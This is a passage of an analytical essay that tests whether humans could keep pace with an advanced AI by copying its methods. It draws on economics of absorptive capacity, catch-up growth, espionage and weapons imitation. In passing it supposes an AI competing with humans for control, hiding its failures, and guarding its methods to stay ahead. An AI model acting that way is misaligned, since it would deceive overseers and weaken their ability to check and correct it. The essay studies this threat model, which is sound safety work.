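People could make this mistake with AI if many systems tried reckless strategies and the leader was the one whose gamble succeeded. A long record of success would make this much less likely. An AI relying on luck would have a one-in-ten-billion chance of winning ten independent gambles with one-in-ten odds each, so skill would be a far better explanation. People would still need to see all of its attempts, because an AI that could hide its failures could make almost any strategy look reliable.

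### What the simulations leave out

Most of the evidence about complex strategies comes from models, and nobody knows what values of *N* and *K* would describe a real company. The models usually set the effects of interactions at random, whereas real businesses often divide work so that most interactions stay within a department. That should make their strategies easier to copy than a highly interdependent one in the model.

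The simulations also leave out ways that real followers learn, such as asking why a practice works, consulting an engineer or trying it in one branch first. An airline manager might realise that short stops are easier with a single type of aircraft, and introduce the two together. This causal knowledge lets a real follower skip many combinations that a simulated one would have to try.

In other ways, the models make copying easier than it really is. Firms in Csaszar and Siggelkow's model learn the exact value of every neighbouring strategy in a single period, while a real company may wait years for a result that is distorted by chance. The landscape also stays the same throughout each run, and copying a strategy does not make it less profitable. A real leader can change its strategy before the follower has finished adjusting.

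These models can therefore show that a follower may fail to copy a strategy it can see in full, but not how often this happens. They are probably most relevant to unaided people facing an AI whose methods they don't understand, since those people would be most like the blind searchers in the simulations. People with a capable aligned AI could test thousands of variations on a computer before trying any, if they could simulate the strategy's environment realistically enough.

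## Absorptive capacity, or what a follower must already be able to do

A follower can have a complete description of the leader's technology and still be unable to use it. Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen (2000), in *Mapping the Two Faces of R&D*, give the example of the jet engine plans that Britain supplied to the United States during the Second World War. American engineers took ten months to redraw the plans to suit American practice, and they could do this because they already built aircraft engines. A country that had never built an aircraft engine would presumably have got much less from the same plans.

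Such a country lacks absorptive capacity, which Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define in *Absorptive Capacity* as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argue that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows, and support this with research on how individuals learn. Students who knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. In another study, almost all the students wrote new programs by analogy with examples, and their success depended on how well they understood why the examples worked. The volunteers who improved a rolling wheel without understanding it had an easier task, because they only had to adjust a wheel that already worked.

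### Research as a way of learning from others

Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that research and development produces both new information and the ability to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. Economists had previously treated new information as its only product.

If a firm needs its own researchers to make use of knowledge that leaks from other firms, leakage gives it a reason to employ them. Cohen and Levinthal showed that leakage can increase the total amount of research for this reason. In the traditional view, leakage discourages research, because rivals share the benefits and each firm can wait for somebody else's results. Cohen and Levinthal's argument also helps explain why managers rated independent research as the best way to learn about a rival's technology.

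A firm needs to have done more research of its own to use knowledge that is complex or that was developed for purposes unlike the firm's. If anyone could use the knowledge without expertise, the firm's research would add nothing to its absorptive capacity. An AI's methods could be both complex and developed for purposes unlike those of the humans copying them.

Firms can't easily buy absorptive capacity when they need it. New technical staff often take a long time to become useful, partly because they have to learn how the firm works. A firm can rely on what Cohen and Levinthal call a gatekeeper, someone who follows outside research and explains it to colleagues, but the colleagues still need enough background to understand the explanation.

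Waiting makes the problem worse. A firm that already knows a subject can learn more about it cheaply and recognize early which new developments are likely to matter. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may miss those signs, and may have too much to learn by the time a new technology's value is obvious. Cohen and Levinthal call this lockout. It can persist even if everyone at the firm behaves sensibly, because catching up may cost more than it is worth.

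### How much research helps countries that are behind

Griffith and colleagues tested these ideas on manufacturing industries in 12 developed countries from the early 1970s to the early 1990s. In the published version (2004), they conclude that research contributes substantially to both innovation and catching up. The figures below come from the working paper.

For each industry and year, the researchers identified the country with the highest productivity, meaning output after allowing for the labour and capital used. They treated that country as the frontier. Let *r* be a follower's spending on research as a share of its output, and let *d* be its distance from the frontier, measured as the natural logarithm of the frontier's productivity divided by the follower's. In simplified form, their equation for the follower's productivity growth is

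growth = *ρr* + *δ*₁*d* + *δ*₂*rd* + other influences.

The first term represents the follower's own innovations. The second is catch-up that happens regardless of research, and the third is catch-up that depends on research. An extra unit of research therefore raises growth by *ρ* + *δ*₂*d*, which is larger for countries further behind. In a version that also allows for education, *ρ* is 0.412 and *δ*₂ is 0.838.

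| Country | Average manufacturing productivity, as a share of the frontier's | Extra growth per year if research spending rises by 1% of output |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 99% | 0.42 percentage points |
| Germany | 90% | 0.50 |
| Japan | 70% | 0.71 |
| United Kingdom | 63% | 0.81 |
| Finland | 52% | 0.95 |

By these estimates, research did more than twice as much for productivity growth in Finland as in the United States. The pattern also appeared when the researchers let the effect differ freely between industries and countries, with a median of 2.42 for those far from the frontier and 0.17 for those close to it.

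Higher education helped in the same two ways. It accounted for 57% to 83% of each country's predicted catch-up between the late 1970s and the late 1980s, and research accounted for the rest. Once the equation allowed for both, the catch-up that didn't depend on either was small enough to be due to chance, so these countries do not seem to have caught up just because there was something to copy.

The study can't rule out that firms did more research in industries where they already expected productivity to rise. It also covers only developed countries, and even Finland averaged more than half of the frontier's productivity, so the table doesn't show that research keeps becoming more effective as the gap widens.

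### Followers that are very far behind

Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, describe two forces that work against each other. A follower that is far behind has more to gain each time it copies something successfully, but it may also need more skilled people to copy anything at all. In the simple model they use, a follower's growth rate is

*g* = *n* + *m*(1/*a* − 1),

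where *n* is growth from its own innovations, *a* is its productivity as a share of the leader's, and *m* is the share of the gap that it closes each year by imitation.

Suppose *n* is 1% and *m* is 6%. If the leader grows by 4% a year, the follower settles at two-thirds of the leader's productivity, where it also grows by 4%. If the leader grows by 13% a year, the follower settles at one-third and also grows by 13%, because the wider gap gives it more to copy.

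This result assumes that the follower can still close 6% of the gap each year when the gap is wide. Suppose instead that *m* shrinks in proportion to *a*, because a less advanced follower understands less of what the leader does. Imitation then adds 6% × (1 − *a*) to growth, which is at most six percentage points. The follower can keep pace with a leader that grows by 4% a year, at half the leader's productivity. But its total growth can never exceed 7%, so it falls further behind every year if the leader grows by 13%.

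The numbers are invented, but they show why absorptive capacity matters so much to the copying argument. If people understood less of an AI's work as the AI advanced, they could follow it only up to a maximum speed. Aghion and Jaravel similarly conclude that countries with little absorptive capacity may never converge on the frontier unless governments invest in education and research.

### The Soviet copy of the B-29

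In 1944, three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet government, which had no bomber as advanced, kept them. The following year, Stalin ordered the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 as closely as possible.

Tupolev's engineers took one of the aircraft apart and made drawings of the pieces. American manufacturers used aluminium sheet in thicknesses measured in inches, which Soviet mills did not produce, so the engineers had to work out which metric thickness would keep each part strong enough without making it too heavy. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, and Soviet factories built more than 800.

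The Soviet Union took about two years from Stalin's order to the first flight, roughly as long as Boeing had taken from its prototype contract. Copying therefore saved little time at this stage, but it greatly reduced the risk of building a bomber that did not work.

Tupolev had been designing large aircraft since the 1920s, and his team was already working on a four-engined bomber of its own. Soviet factories had built American Wright engines under licence in the 1930s, and the Tu-4 flew with a Soviet engine descended from them. Tupolev's team already knew how to build bombers when the captured B-29s gave it details it lacked.

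### East Germany's industrial spies

East Germany tried to copy technology for its whole economy. Western countries restricted exports of advanced goods to the communist bloc, so East Germany's security service, the Stasi, recruited informants in Western companies and universities, many of them mid-ranking engineers. A Stasi database that survived the fall of the Berlin Wall lists 189,725 pieces of information received between 1970 and 1989, with dates, sources and keywords.

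Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used this database to measure what the spying was worth. In a 2017 version of the study, they explain that they used the keywords to match each item to an industry, then tested whether East German industries that received more information narrowed the gap with their West German counterparts. They allowed for each side's own research and for how far behind the East German industry started.

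Industries that received more information narrowed their productivity gap with West Germany. This could have happened because the Stasi targeted industries that were about to improve anyway, so Glitz and Meyersson ran two further tests. One counted only information from informants already active at the start of the period, and the other used cases where an informant suddenly stopped reporting. Both gave somewhat larger effects than the original analysis. The stolen information also had no effect on the productivity gap between West Germany and other developed countries, as one would expect if only East Germany was using it.

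The 2020 article estimates that without espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. A ratio of 40%, for example, would have been about 35%. The size of this effect is uncertain. The 2017 version estimated a considerably smaller one, with an average productivity gap of 189% in 1989 that would have been only 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage. The benefit was greatest in electronics, but most of the gap remained even there. The 2017 version estimated that it was 416% and would have been 562% without espionage.

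A small number of high-quality items produced most of the benefit, and stolen information helped more in industries that were already close to the West German frontier. This is compatible with the finding that research helps most in industries far from the frontier, because the two studies measured different things. Research improves a follower's ability to use outside knowledge, while stolen documents add knowledge that the follower can use only if it has that ability. A backward industry that already has many West German documents might therefore gain more from hiring researchers than from getting more documents.

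East Germany did roughly the opposite. Glitz and Meyersson found that espionage tended to crowd out the country's own research and development, measured by patents. The historian Kristie Macrakis considers the programme a failure, partly because secrecy conflicted with the openness that science needs. Glitz and Meyersson disagree, since their estimates include the whole flow of information and still show a productivity gain. Both could be right over different periods, because stolen results can raise productivity for years while the follower gradually loses the researchers it would need to understand later results.

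### Battleships and stealth fighters

Gilli and Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that copying advanced weapons has become much harder since the early twentieth century, despite global trade, instant communication and computer hacking. Imitation gives a follower an advantage only if it can easily acquire the skills and equipment needed to use a foreign design, and if the leader's know-how spreads before the weapon becomes obsolete. They think growing complexity has made both conditions much harder to meet.

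Combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. A set of 300 components contains about 45,000 pairs that could interfere with each other, and a set of 300,000 contains about 45 billion. Most pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do. The software has also grown, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35. Small errors can also have large effects. If the heads of three screws stick out from a stealth aircraft by less than an eighth of an inch, radar can detect it more easily.

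The skills a follower needs have become more specialised too. Car manufacturers could build aircraft during the First World War, and Rolls-Royce was delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year of starting production. Today, manufacturers of military aircraft engines use machine tools more precise than any commercial company needs. A spy ring gave the Soviet Union information on how to make the US Navy's quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. A follower can sometimes buy the equipment it lacks, as the Soviet Union later did when a Japanese company sold it suitable machines in breach of Western export controls.

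Know-how has also spread across larger teams. About 50 engineers designed the F-117 stealth aircraft, and more than 6,000 worked on the F-35. A single defector from the F-35 programme could therefore describe only a small part of it.

Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts to catch up. In 1906, Britain's navy commissioned *Dreadnought*, a battleship so much faster and more powerful than its predecessors that it made them obsolete. Germany had little more than ten years' experience of building modern warships. Its navy had known about the idea of such a ship since 1903 but ignored the intelligence, and Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the navy, opposed larger ships because of their cost. Germany nevertheless matched the British ships within three to five years. Its steelmaker Krupp produced six-inch armour that was about as effective as a British manufacturer's eight-inch armour. When the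 two fleets fought at Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hit their targets.

China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s, hoping to match the American F-22, and drew heavily on foreign technology. Its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth fighters. It obtained the wreck of an F-117 shot down over Serbia. It also bought Russian aircraft and engines, built Russian fighters under licence, and received technical help from Israel. The resulting fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, about 20 years after the project began, which is roughly as long as the F-22 had taken.

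At that point the J-20 still seemed inferior to the F-22. Its shape made it easier to detect from the sides and rear, and the engines designed for it were not ready, although China had spent about $22 billion developing military aircraft engines between 2010 and 2015. The Chinese engines on an earlier fighter copied from a Russian design at one point reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with every 400 for the Russian original. The J-20 did cost less to build. Gilli and Gilli quote estimates of $100–120 million for each J-20 and $143 million for each F-22, a saving of 16% to 30%. Some of that saving may reflect lower Chinese wages rather than copying.

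Even the United States would have found it expensive to copy its own F-22. In 2017, six years after production ended, the US Air Force estimated that restarting it would cost $10 billion.

### How well the comparison holds up

China may have taken longer than Germany because it started further behind, and not because weapons had become more complex. Germany was already building battleships in 1906, although they were inferior to Britain's, while Chinese industry in the late 1990s had experience only with fighters based on Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Two cases are too few to separate these explanations.

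The German and Chinese cases are more convincing as evidence that ability matters more than information. Germany used little information about the British ships but caught up quickly because its steel, chemical and engineering industries were already strong. China had an enormous amount of information about American aircraft and still took two decades to build something similar.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz had warned that military technology could become easier to copy as it came to depend more on commercial products. He and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to Gilli and Gilli's article in *Correspondence* (2019), and Gilli and Gilli replied. Horowitz's warning is more plausible for weapons made largely from commercial parts, such as small drones, than for stealth fighters. Gilli and Gilli accept that some weapons, including missiles, are comparatively cheap and simple, and their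 argument is strongest for aircraft and submarines.

China has made a lot of progress since 2019. It now fits Chinese engines to newly built J-20s, and it has more J-20s than the United States has F-22s. In November 2024 it showed a second stealth fighter, the J-35A, in public, and the next month two new tailless combat aircraft were seen flying over Chinese cities. In September 2025 it released footage of a naval version of the J-35 taking off from an aircraft carrier with an electromagnetic catapult. Engines have taken longer. A J-20 reportedly first flew with two WS-15s, the powerful engines intended for it, in 2023, 18 years after the F-22 entered service. China keeps the performance of its aircraft and engines secret, so outsiders cannot tell how close they are to American ones.

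This progress is compatible with Gilli and Gilli's claim that followers cannot catch up easily or at a small fraction of the leader's cost and time. They did not claim that China would fail, and some readers may have given too little weight to the "yet" in their title. While Chinese engineers struggled to copy foreign aircraft, they were also learning to design their own, and the industry can now make much better use of what it learns from abroad.

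China also had time to learn. The United States stopped building the F-22 in 2011, so China could spend years trying to match an aircraft that was changing little. Complexity had slowed the United States too. An AI that could handle complexity much better than people might keep improving its designs while people were still trying to build the first version.

### What people could do with an AI's stolen plans

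Espionage is most useful to a follower that could build the technology if it had the missing details. Tupolev's engineers and some East German industries were in that position. Espionage is much less useful to a follower that cannot make the parts, judge which details matter or fix what goes wrong. China could close that kind of gap only through years of building and testing.

Suppose people obtained an AI's complete plans for a new computer chip. If the chip used familiar materials and machines, existing chipmakers might be able to produce it within a few years. If it depended on a branch of physics that no human had studied, they would first have to learn the physics, then develop the machines. The plans would still help by showing them what to study, but they could be far behind the AI by the time they finished.

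A weaker aligned AI could act as people's gatekeeper, but it would need enough absorptive capacity to understand the leader. People could increase that capacity by letting it do research in the same fields as the leader, even if it mostly rediscovered what the leader already knew.

That research might look wasteful to people who expected to copy the leader's results, and a government might be tempted to cut it and spend the money on spying, monitoring or factories. The savings would be immediate, but the damage wouldn't appear until the leader produced something that nobody on the human side had the background to understand.

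## Catch-up growth between countries

China's improving aircraft industry is part of a much broader change. According to *Divergence, Big Time* (Pritchett, 1997), Chinese income per person grew by only 0.6% a year between 1870 and 1960, but by 6.5% a year between 1980 and 1994. China could grow much faster than the United States partly because it was adopting machines and methods that other countries already used. Economists call this catch-up growth.

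Keeping up with an AI that kept improving would be more like industrialising a country than copying a single product. A follower would have to adopt thousands of technologies, retrain its workers and reorganise its firms while the leader moved further ahead. Economic history shows how often whole societies have caught up in this way.

### The advantage of backwardness

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron made the best-known optimistic case in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962). He argued that countries that industrialise late do so differently from the leaders, and often faster. A latecomer can skip stages by adopting the leaders' newest technology, as Japan did after 1868 and Soviet Russia did later. Gerschenkron also thought that more backward countries relied more on special institutions to supply capital and guidance, such as investment banks in Germany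 and the state in Russia.

Abramovitz (1986), in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, attributed a follower's advantage to its outdated equipment. Suppose the best machines improve by 2% a year. If a leader replaces a 20-year-old machine that was the best available when it was new, the best new machine is about 49% better. If a follower replaces a 20-year-old machine whose design was already 30 years out of date when it was installed, the best new machine is about 169% better. The follower's advantage shrinks as it catches up, because its old machines become more like the leader's.

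Abramovitz added that a country is usually backward for a reason, which may also prevent it from catching up. To catch up, it needs what he called social capability, which includes education, experience of running large firms, banks that can finance them, and laws and customs that let new firms challenge old ones. A country's potential for growth is therefore greatest when it is "technologically backward but socially advanced". Social capability resembles a firm's absorptive capacity, but describes a whole society.

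Abramovitz admitted that nobody knew exactly what social capability was or how to measure it. This makes the idea hard to test, since anyone can say afterward that a country which failed to catch up must have lacked it.

His evidence came from 16 industrial countries between 1870 and 1979. Those that started with lower productivity grew faster, and the rank correlation between starting level and later growth was −0.97, although errors in the early data probably exaggerate it. The followers' productivity levels became much more alike, but on average they did not narrow their gap with the United States over the whole period. American methods suited a country with a huge market and plentiful land and minerals, and most followers had neither.

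The followers caught up fastest in the 25 years after the Second World War. The war had widened their productivity gap with the United States, their people were better educated than before, and trade and investment were recovering. Abramovitz thought rapid catch-up needed a large gap, enough social capability, and circumstances that let countries use it.

### Two kinds of convergence

Economists distinguish between unconditional and conditional convergence. Convergence is unconditional if poorer countries tend to grow faster than richer ones regardless of their schools, policies and institutions. It is conditional if poorer countries tend to grow faster only when compared with richer ones that are similar in those respects. With conditional convergence, a country with poor schools may approach a long-run income level far below the leader's.

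Unconditional convergence would support the copying argument, because it would suggest that followers generally catch up once there is something to copy. If convergence is conditional, whether a follower catches up depends on what else it has.

### How far behind a follower ends up

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, proposed a simple model of catching up, starting with the example of American farmers. Educated farmers tended to adopt new methods early because they could judge which were promising, while less educated farmers sensibly waited to see whether the methods worked for their neighbours. Nelson and Phelps concluded that education speeds the spread of technology.

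In their main model, *T* is the level of the best technology available and grows at a rate *g*. The follower uses technology at a lower level, *A*, and closes a fraction *c* of the gap each year:

d*A*/d*t* = *c*(*T* − *A*).

A better-educated follower has a higher *c*. Let *a* = *A*/*T*, the follower's level as a share of the frontier. The growth rate of *a* is the growth rate of *A* minus *g*, or *c*(1/*a* − 1) − *g*. Multiplying by *a* gives

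d*a*/d*t* = *c* − (*c* + *g*)*a*,

which is zero when

*a* = *c*/(*c* + *g*).

A follower moves towards this level whether it starts above or below it. Once there, it grows as fast as the leader but never catches up. Aghion and Jaravel use this formula for a follower that does no innovating of its own.

Suppose *c* is 5%. If the frontier grows by 2% a year, the follower settles at 5/7, or 71%, of the frontier. If the frontier grows by 30% a year, the follower settles at 5/35, or 14%. The follower's lag, ln(1/*a*)/*g*, is the number of years since the frontier was at the follower's present level. It is about 17 years when the frontier grows by 2% a year and about 6.5 years when it grows by 30%.

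The number of years a follower is behind is therefore a misleading measure of how well it is doing. At the slower rate, the frontier improves by a factor of 1.4 in 17 years, while at the faster rate it improves by a factor of seven in 6.5 years. People six or seven years behind a rapidly improving AI might think they were keeping up well, because poor countries have often been decades behind rich ones.

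The decline would also be quick. If the frontier's growth suddenly rose from 2% to 30%, the follower would complete half of its fall from 71% to 14% in about two years. Doubling *c* from 5% to 10% would raise its final level to 25%. To stay at 71%, it would have to raise *c* to 75%, 15 times the original value.

Nelson and Phelps also described a model in which the follower always stays the same number of years behind. They thought this less realistic, because followers have more reason to hurry when the technology they lack is more profitable. This model also leaves the follower much further behind if the frontier accelerates. A follower that remained 17 years behind a frontier growing by 30% a year would have 0.6% of the leader's level of technology.

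### When followers fall behind without limit

Both of these models assume that a very wide gap doesn't make copying harder. Benhabib and Spiegel (2005), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compared the main model with a logistic version, in which copying becomes harder as the gap widens, as in the earlier variation on Aghion and Jaravel's model. If the follower has no growth of its own, its level relative to the frontier changes at the rate

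(1/*a*) d*a*/d*t* = *c*(1 − *a*) − *g*.

If *c* is greater than *g*, the follower's share of the frontier settles at 1 − *g*/*c*. Otherwise its share shrinks towards zero, because copying can never add more than *c* to its growth rate.

The table gives the follower's long-run level as a share of the frontier under all three assumptions.

| Assumption about the follower | Frontier grows 2% a year | Frontier grows 10% a year | Frontier grows 30% a year |
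|---|---|---|---|
| Always 17 years behind | 71% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Closes 5% of the gap each year | 71% | 33% | 14% |
| Logistic version, with *c* at 5% | 60% | Falls towards zero | Falls towards zero |

When the frontier grows slowly, the three assumptions give fairly similar results. The economies economists have studied mostly followed a slow frontier, so history is a poor guide to which assumption would apply to a fast-moving AI.

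The choice matters a great deal in Christiano's example, where humans start with 99% of the resources. If their resources become 14% as productive as the AI's, humans still produce about 93% of total output, and they can keep that share as long as the AI does not use its higher productivity to gather resources faster. In the logistic version, if humans start at 60% of the AI's productivity and the AI's technology then grows by 30% a year, the human share of output falls to about 81% after ten years and 26% after 20, even if humans keep all their original resources.

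Benhabib and Spiegel tested the models on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, using an equation with a parameter, *s*, that is −1 in the Nelson–Phelps model and 1 in the logistic version. In a draft, Benhabib and Spiegel (2002) estimated *s* at 2.3. The estimate was not significantly different from 1 but was above zero at the 10% significance level, which favours the logistic version, though not conclusively.

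Benhabib and Spiegel estimated that a country's adults needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 for its productivity to grow at least as fast as that of the United States. Twenty-seven countries had less, and 22 of them fell further behind. Benhabib and Spiegel say this is not a formal test. They estimated the threshold from the same growth records that they then compared it with, which made agreement more likely. By 1995 the threshold had risen to 1.95 years because American education had improved, and only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it.

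The low threshold is encouraging, because it suggests that modest schooling was enough to keep a country from falling steadily further behind American productivity in the late twentieth century. But in the logistic model, the threshold rises when the leader grows faster, and nobody knows how much education or AI assistance people would need to follow a frontier growing by 30% a year.

### Two centuries of divergence

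For most of modern history, poor countries as a group did not catch up. Pritchett estimated that the richest country's income per person was 8.7 times the poorest country's in 1870, 38.5 times in 1960 and 45.2 times in 1990.

No reliable figures exist for many poor countries in 1870, so Pritchett estimated the lowest income they could have had. He chose $250 a year in 1985 prices, adjusted for differences in the cost of living, because people with less would have been too badly nourished for the population to grow. American income was about $2,060. If the poorest country actually had more than $250, the ratio in 1870 was below 8.7 and the later divergence was greater than he estimated.

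Pritchett's work also shows why Abramovitz's 16 countries give too hopeful a picture. All were rich by the time economists assembled the data. The sample therefore includes Japan, which started poor and became rich, but leaves out Argentina, which was once relatively rich and fell behind. Abramovitz recognised this bias himself and doubted that a wider sample would show the same convergence.

Poor countries fell behind even though new technology reached them. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) studied how 25 major technologies spread through 139 countries over two centuries. They plotted each country's use of a technology over time, measured, for example, by telephone lines relative to the size of the economy. The curves had similar shapes across countries. A curve further to the right meant that the technology arrived later, and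 a lower curve meant that the country used it less intensively even after it arrived.

Technologies took an average of 42 years after their invention to reach a country. This adoption lag fell over time, and it fell most in poor countries, which narrowed their gap with rich ones. But the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries used the technologies widened. On average, non-Western countries used a technology about half as intensively as Western ones (Comin and Mestieri count Japan as Western).

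Western incomes were 1.9 times non-Western incomes in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri calculated that differences in the spread of technology could account for about three-quarters of this increase. The late arrival of technologies in non-Western countries mattered most in the nineteenth century, and their less intensive use there mattered most in the twentieth. Comin and Mestieri did not try to explain why use diverged, but possible reasons include taxes, poor roads, lack of credit and opposition from established businesses.

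Results on catch-up growth between countries suggest that the date a follower first copies a technology is a poor predictor of how much the follower will gain. If people reproduced an AI's new manufacturing method in one laboratory within a year, most factories could still be using the old method a decade later.

### Convergence since the 1990s

Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian found in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* that poorer countries had been slowly catching up with richer ones since the mid-1990s. Of the 43 countries the World Bank classed as low-income in 1990, 65% had since grown faster than the average high-income country, according to the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington.

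Kremer, Willis and You, in *Converging to Convergence*, found a trend towards unconditional convergence from 1990 and actual convergence from 2000. They attribute it to both faster growth in poor countries and slower growth at the frontier, while Patel and colleagues attribute it mostly to faster growth in poor countries. This matters for the copying argument because followers of an AI that kept accelerating would get no help from a slowdown at the frontier.

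Kremer, Willis and You also found that education, policies and institutions had become more alike across countries. Poor countries may therefore have started catching up partly because more of them met the conditions for it, as one would expect from Abramovitz's argument.

Manufacturing seemed to be an exception to the earlier failure to converge. *Unconditional Convergence in Manufacturing* (Rodrik, 2013) found that output per worker in manufacturing converged by about 2.9% a year across 118 countries, even though whole economies did not. At that rate, a country's manufacturing output per worker could rise from 10% of the frontier level to about 36% in 28 years. The result suggested that factories could catch up almost anywhere, and that poor countries stayed poor because too few of their people worked in them.

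Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2026) reassessed Rodrik's result with more recent data and found no unconditional convergence in manufacturing among 68 countries between 1990 and 2018. Rodrik had used surveys that often left out small or unregistered firms and workers hired off the books. If a factory with 100 workers makes goods worth $1 million a year and stops reporting 20 of those workers, its measured output per worker rises from $10,000 to $12,500, although its actual output per worker is unchanged.

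Herrendorf and colleagues used newer data designed to include informal work. For the 48 countries and ten years that both datasets covered, they found convergence in Rodrik's data but not in the newer data. The convergence in Rodrik's data also disappeared when they removed countries where the share of workers covered by the surveys had fallen sharply. Rodrik had said that his finding applied to formal manufacturing, but Herrendorf and colleagues argue that even this narrower claim is unreliable, because formal firms in poor countries employ many informal workers.

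They did find modest convergence in agriculture, in services such as retail and transport, and in whole economies. At the rate they found for whole economies, a country at 10% of the frontier in 1990 would have reached only about 16% by 2018. Convergence since the 1990s has therefore been very slow, and the claim that factories in every follower country will catch up no longer has good support.

Many of the poorest countries have since fallen further behind rich ones. The World Bank reported in 2024 that income per person was growing more slowly in about half of the 75 countries eligible for its cheapest loans than in rich countries over 2020–2024. In January 2026 it reported that income per person was still below its 2019 level in about a quarter of developing economies, but above it in almost all advanced economies. India, China and Vietnam continued to catch up, growing much faster than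 the rich countries. The pandemic and heavy debts make these years a poor guide to the long-run trend.

### What South Korea, Taiwan and China did besides copying

South Korea's income per person grew by 6.9% a year from 1960 to 1992, and Taiwan's by about 6.3%. Such growth was rare. Pritchett found that only 11 of 108 developing countries grew by more than 4.2% a year between 1960 and 1990, while 16 became poorer.

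Both places had unusually favourable conditions for catching up. Their governments broke up large estates soon after the Second World War and expanded schooling. Families and firms saved a great deal, which helped pay for factories. Millions of people moved from farms into more productive jobs.

In 1995 the economist Alwyn Young calculated that this accumulation explained most of their growth. Output grew by roughly 10% a year between the mid-1960s and 1990, but only about two percentage points of that came from higher productivity rather than extra workers, education and equipment. That figure probably understates the value of copying, since much of the new equipment contained foreign technology. Even so, a country with the same technology that did not invest in schools and factories would have grown much more slowly.

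South Korea's government controlled the main banks and gave cheap loans to firms that met export targets. Export sales helped it judge whether firms were learning, because foreign customers would not buy bad products out of loyalty. Hyundai began by assembling Ford cars in 1968. In 1975 it started making its own car, with a Japanese engine, an Italian body design and help from a British manager. It did not produce an engine of its own design until 1991.

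Taiwan's government set up a research institute that licensed chip technology from the American company RCA in 1976 and sent engineers to the United States for training. The institute later helped create several companies, including TSMC in 1987. TSMC adopted an unusual strategy of making only chips that other companies designed, and it eventually overtook the firms Taiwan had learned from. Copying gave Taiwan the skills to enter the industry, but TSMC did not become the leader by copying another company's business.

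China's government let farmers sell part of their harvest from the late 1970s, then gradually allowed more private and foreign businesses. Hundreds of millions of people left farming. In industries such as car-making, foreign companies had to form joint ventures with Chinese firms, which gave local engineers experience with foreign methods. From 2004, China bought high-speed train designs from Japanese and European manufacturers, and its engineers later developed their own. China also greatly increased its research spending, which now exceeds 2.5% of its output.

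Economists disagree about how much government direction contributed. Many other countries protected favoured industries and gave them cheap loans with poor results, so studying only these three cases would repeat the error of learning only from winners. The safer conclusion is that all three invested heavily in education, equipment and their own engineering while they copied. People trying to follow an AI would probably need similar investments, and would have to make many of them before knowing which of its technologies they would need.

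### An AI as the leading country

Rich countries usually helped poorer ones catch up, even if they did so for profit. Rodrik points out that poor countries could sell to world markets, buy ready-made technology and borrow from rich countries. South Korea, Taiwan and China all used American markets and sent students to American universities. An AI competing with humans for control would have little reason to offer any of this.

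Even ordinary trade could hurt a follower. In Abramovitz's example, Ireland industrialised later because cheap British cotton cloth ruined its linen industry and young men left for jobs in Britain and America. An AI could similarly undersell human firms before they learned to use its methods, without intending to stop them from learning.

Leading countries have rarely made a sustained effort to stop followers from catching up, and people have often evaded their restrictions. Britain restricted the emigration of skilled workers until the 1820s and the export of many machines until 1843, but workers and designs still reached Europe and America. The United States has limited China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them since 2022. It is too early to know how much this will slow China in the long run. An AI could guard its methods more closely than a country can if it had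 no employees who might emigrate.

The frontier also moved slowly enough for followers to recover from long delays. American income per person grew by about 1.7% a year between 1870 and 1960, so steadily that Pritchett could use the trend from 1870 to 1929 to predict income in 1994 to within 10%. South Korea was still very poor in 1960 but had plenty of time to catch up. Hyundai took 23 years to progress from assembling Fords to designing an engine. With continuous compounding, a frontier that grows by 2% a year improves by about 58% over 23 years, while one that grows by 30% a year improves about 1,000-fold.

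Poor countries lacked capital as well as technology, but humans in Christiano's example would start with nearly all of the world's factories, laboratories and computers. They could invest heavily in catching up, and an aligned AI could train people, adapt designs and run experiments for them. This help would have to speed up copying enormously. Even in the more forgiving Nelson–Phelps model, a follower needs to copy fast enough to close half of a fixed gap in about 18 months just to stay at three-fifths of a frontier that grows by 30% a year.

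## Copies that come too late or do not pay the copier

South Korea took decades to catch up with countries that were improving slowly, and copying them late still made it rich. A late copy is worth less when the leader is improving quickly, and it may be worth nothing if the leader has already used its strategy to disarm the follower. Some strategies also benefit the leader much more than they would benefit a copier. These problems threaten the last two premises of the copying argument, that the follower acts in time and that it gains as much as the leader did.

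### What a lag costs

If a leader's capability doubles every *D* months and a follower is always *L* months behind, the leader is 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as the follower. With a six-month lag, a leader whose capability doubles every six months is twice as capable as the follower, and one whose capability doubles every month is 64 times as capable. To stay within a factor of two of the faster leader, the follower would have to cut its lag to one month.

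The lag also does not show how long the follower would need to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models AI development in two rival countries, distinguishes the lag from catch-up time, which is how many months the leader could stop and still be ahead. For example, two followers could both lag six months behind a leader that is 64 times as capable as they are. If the leader stopped, a follower that doubles its capability every two weeks would catch up in about three months, while one that doubles it every two months would need a year.

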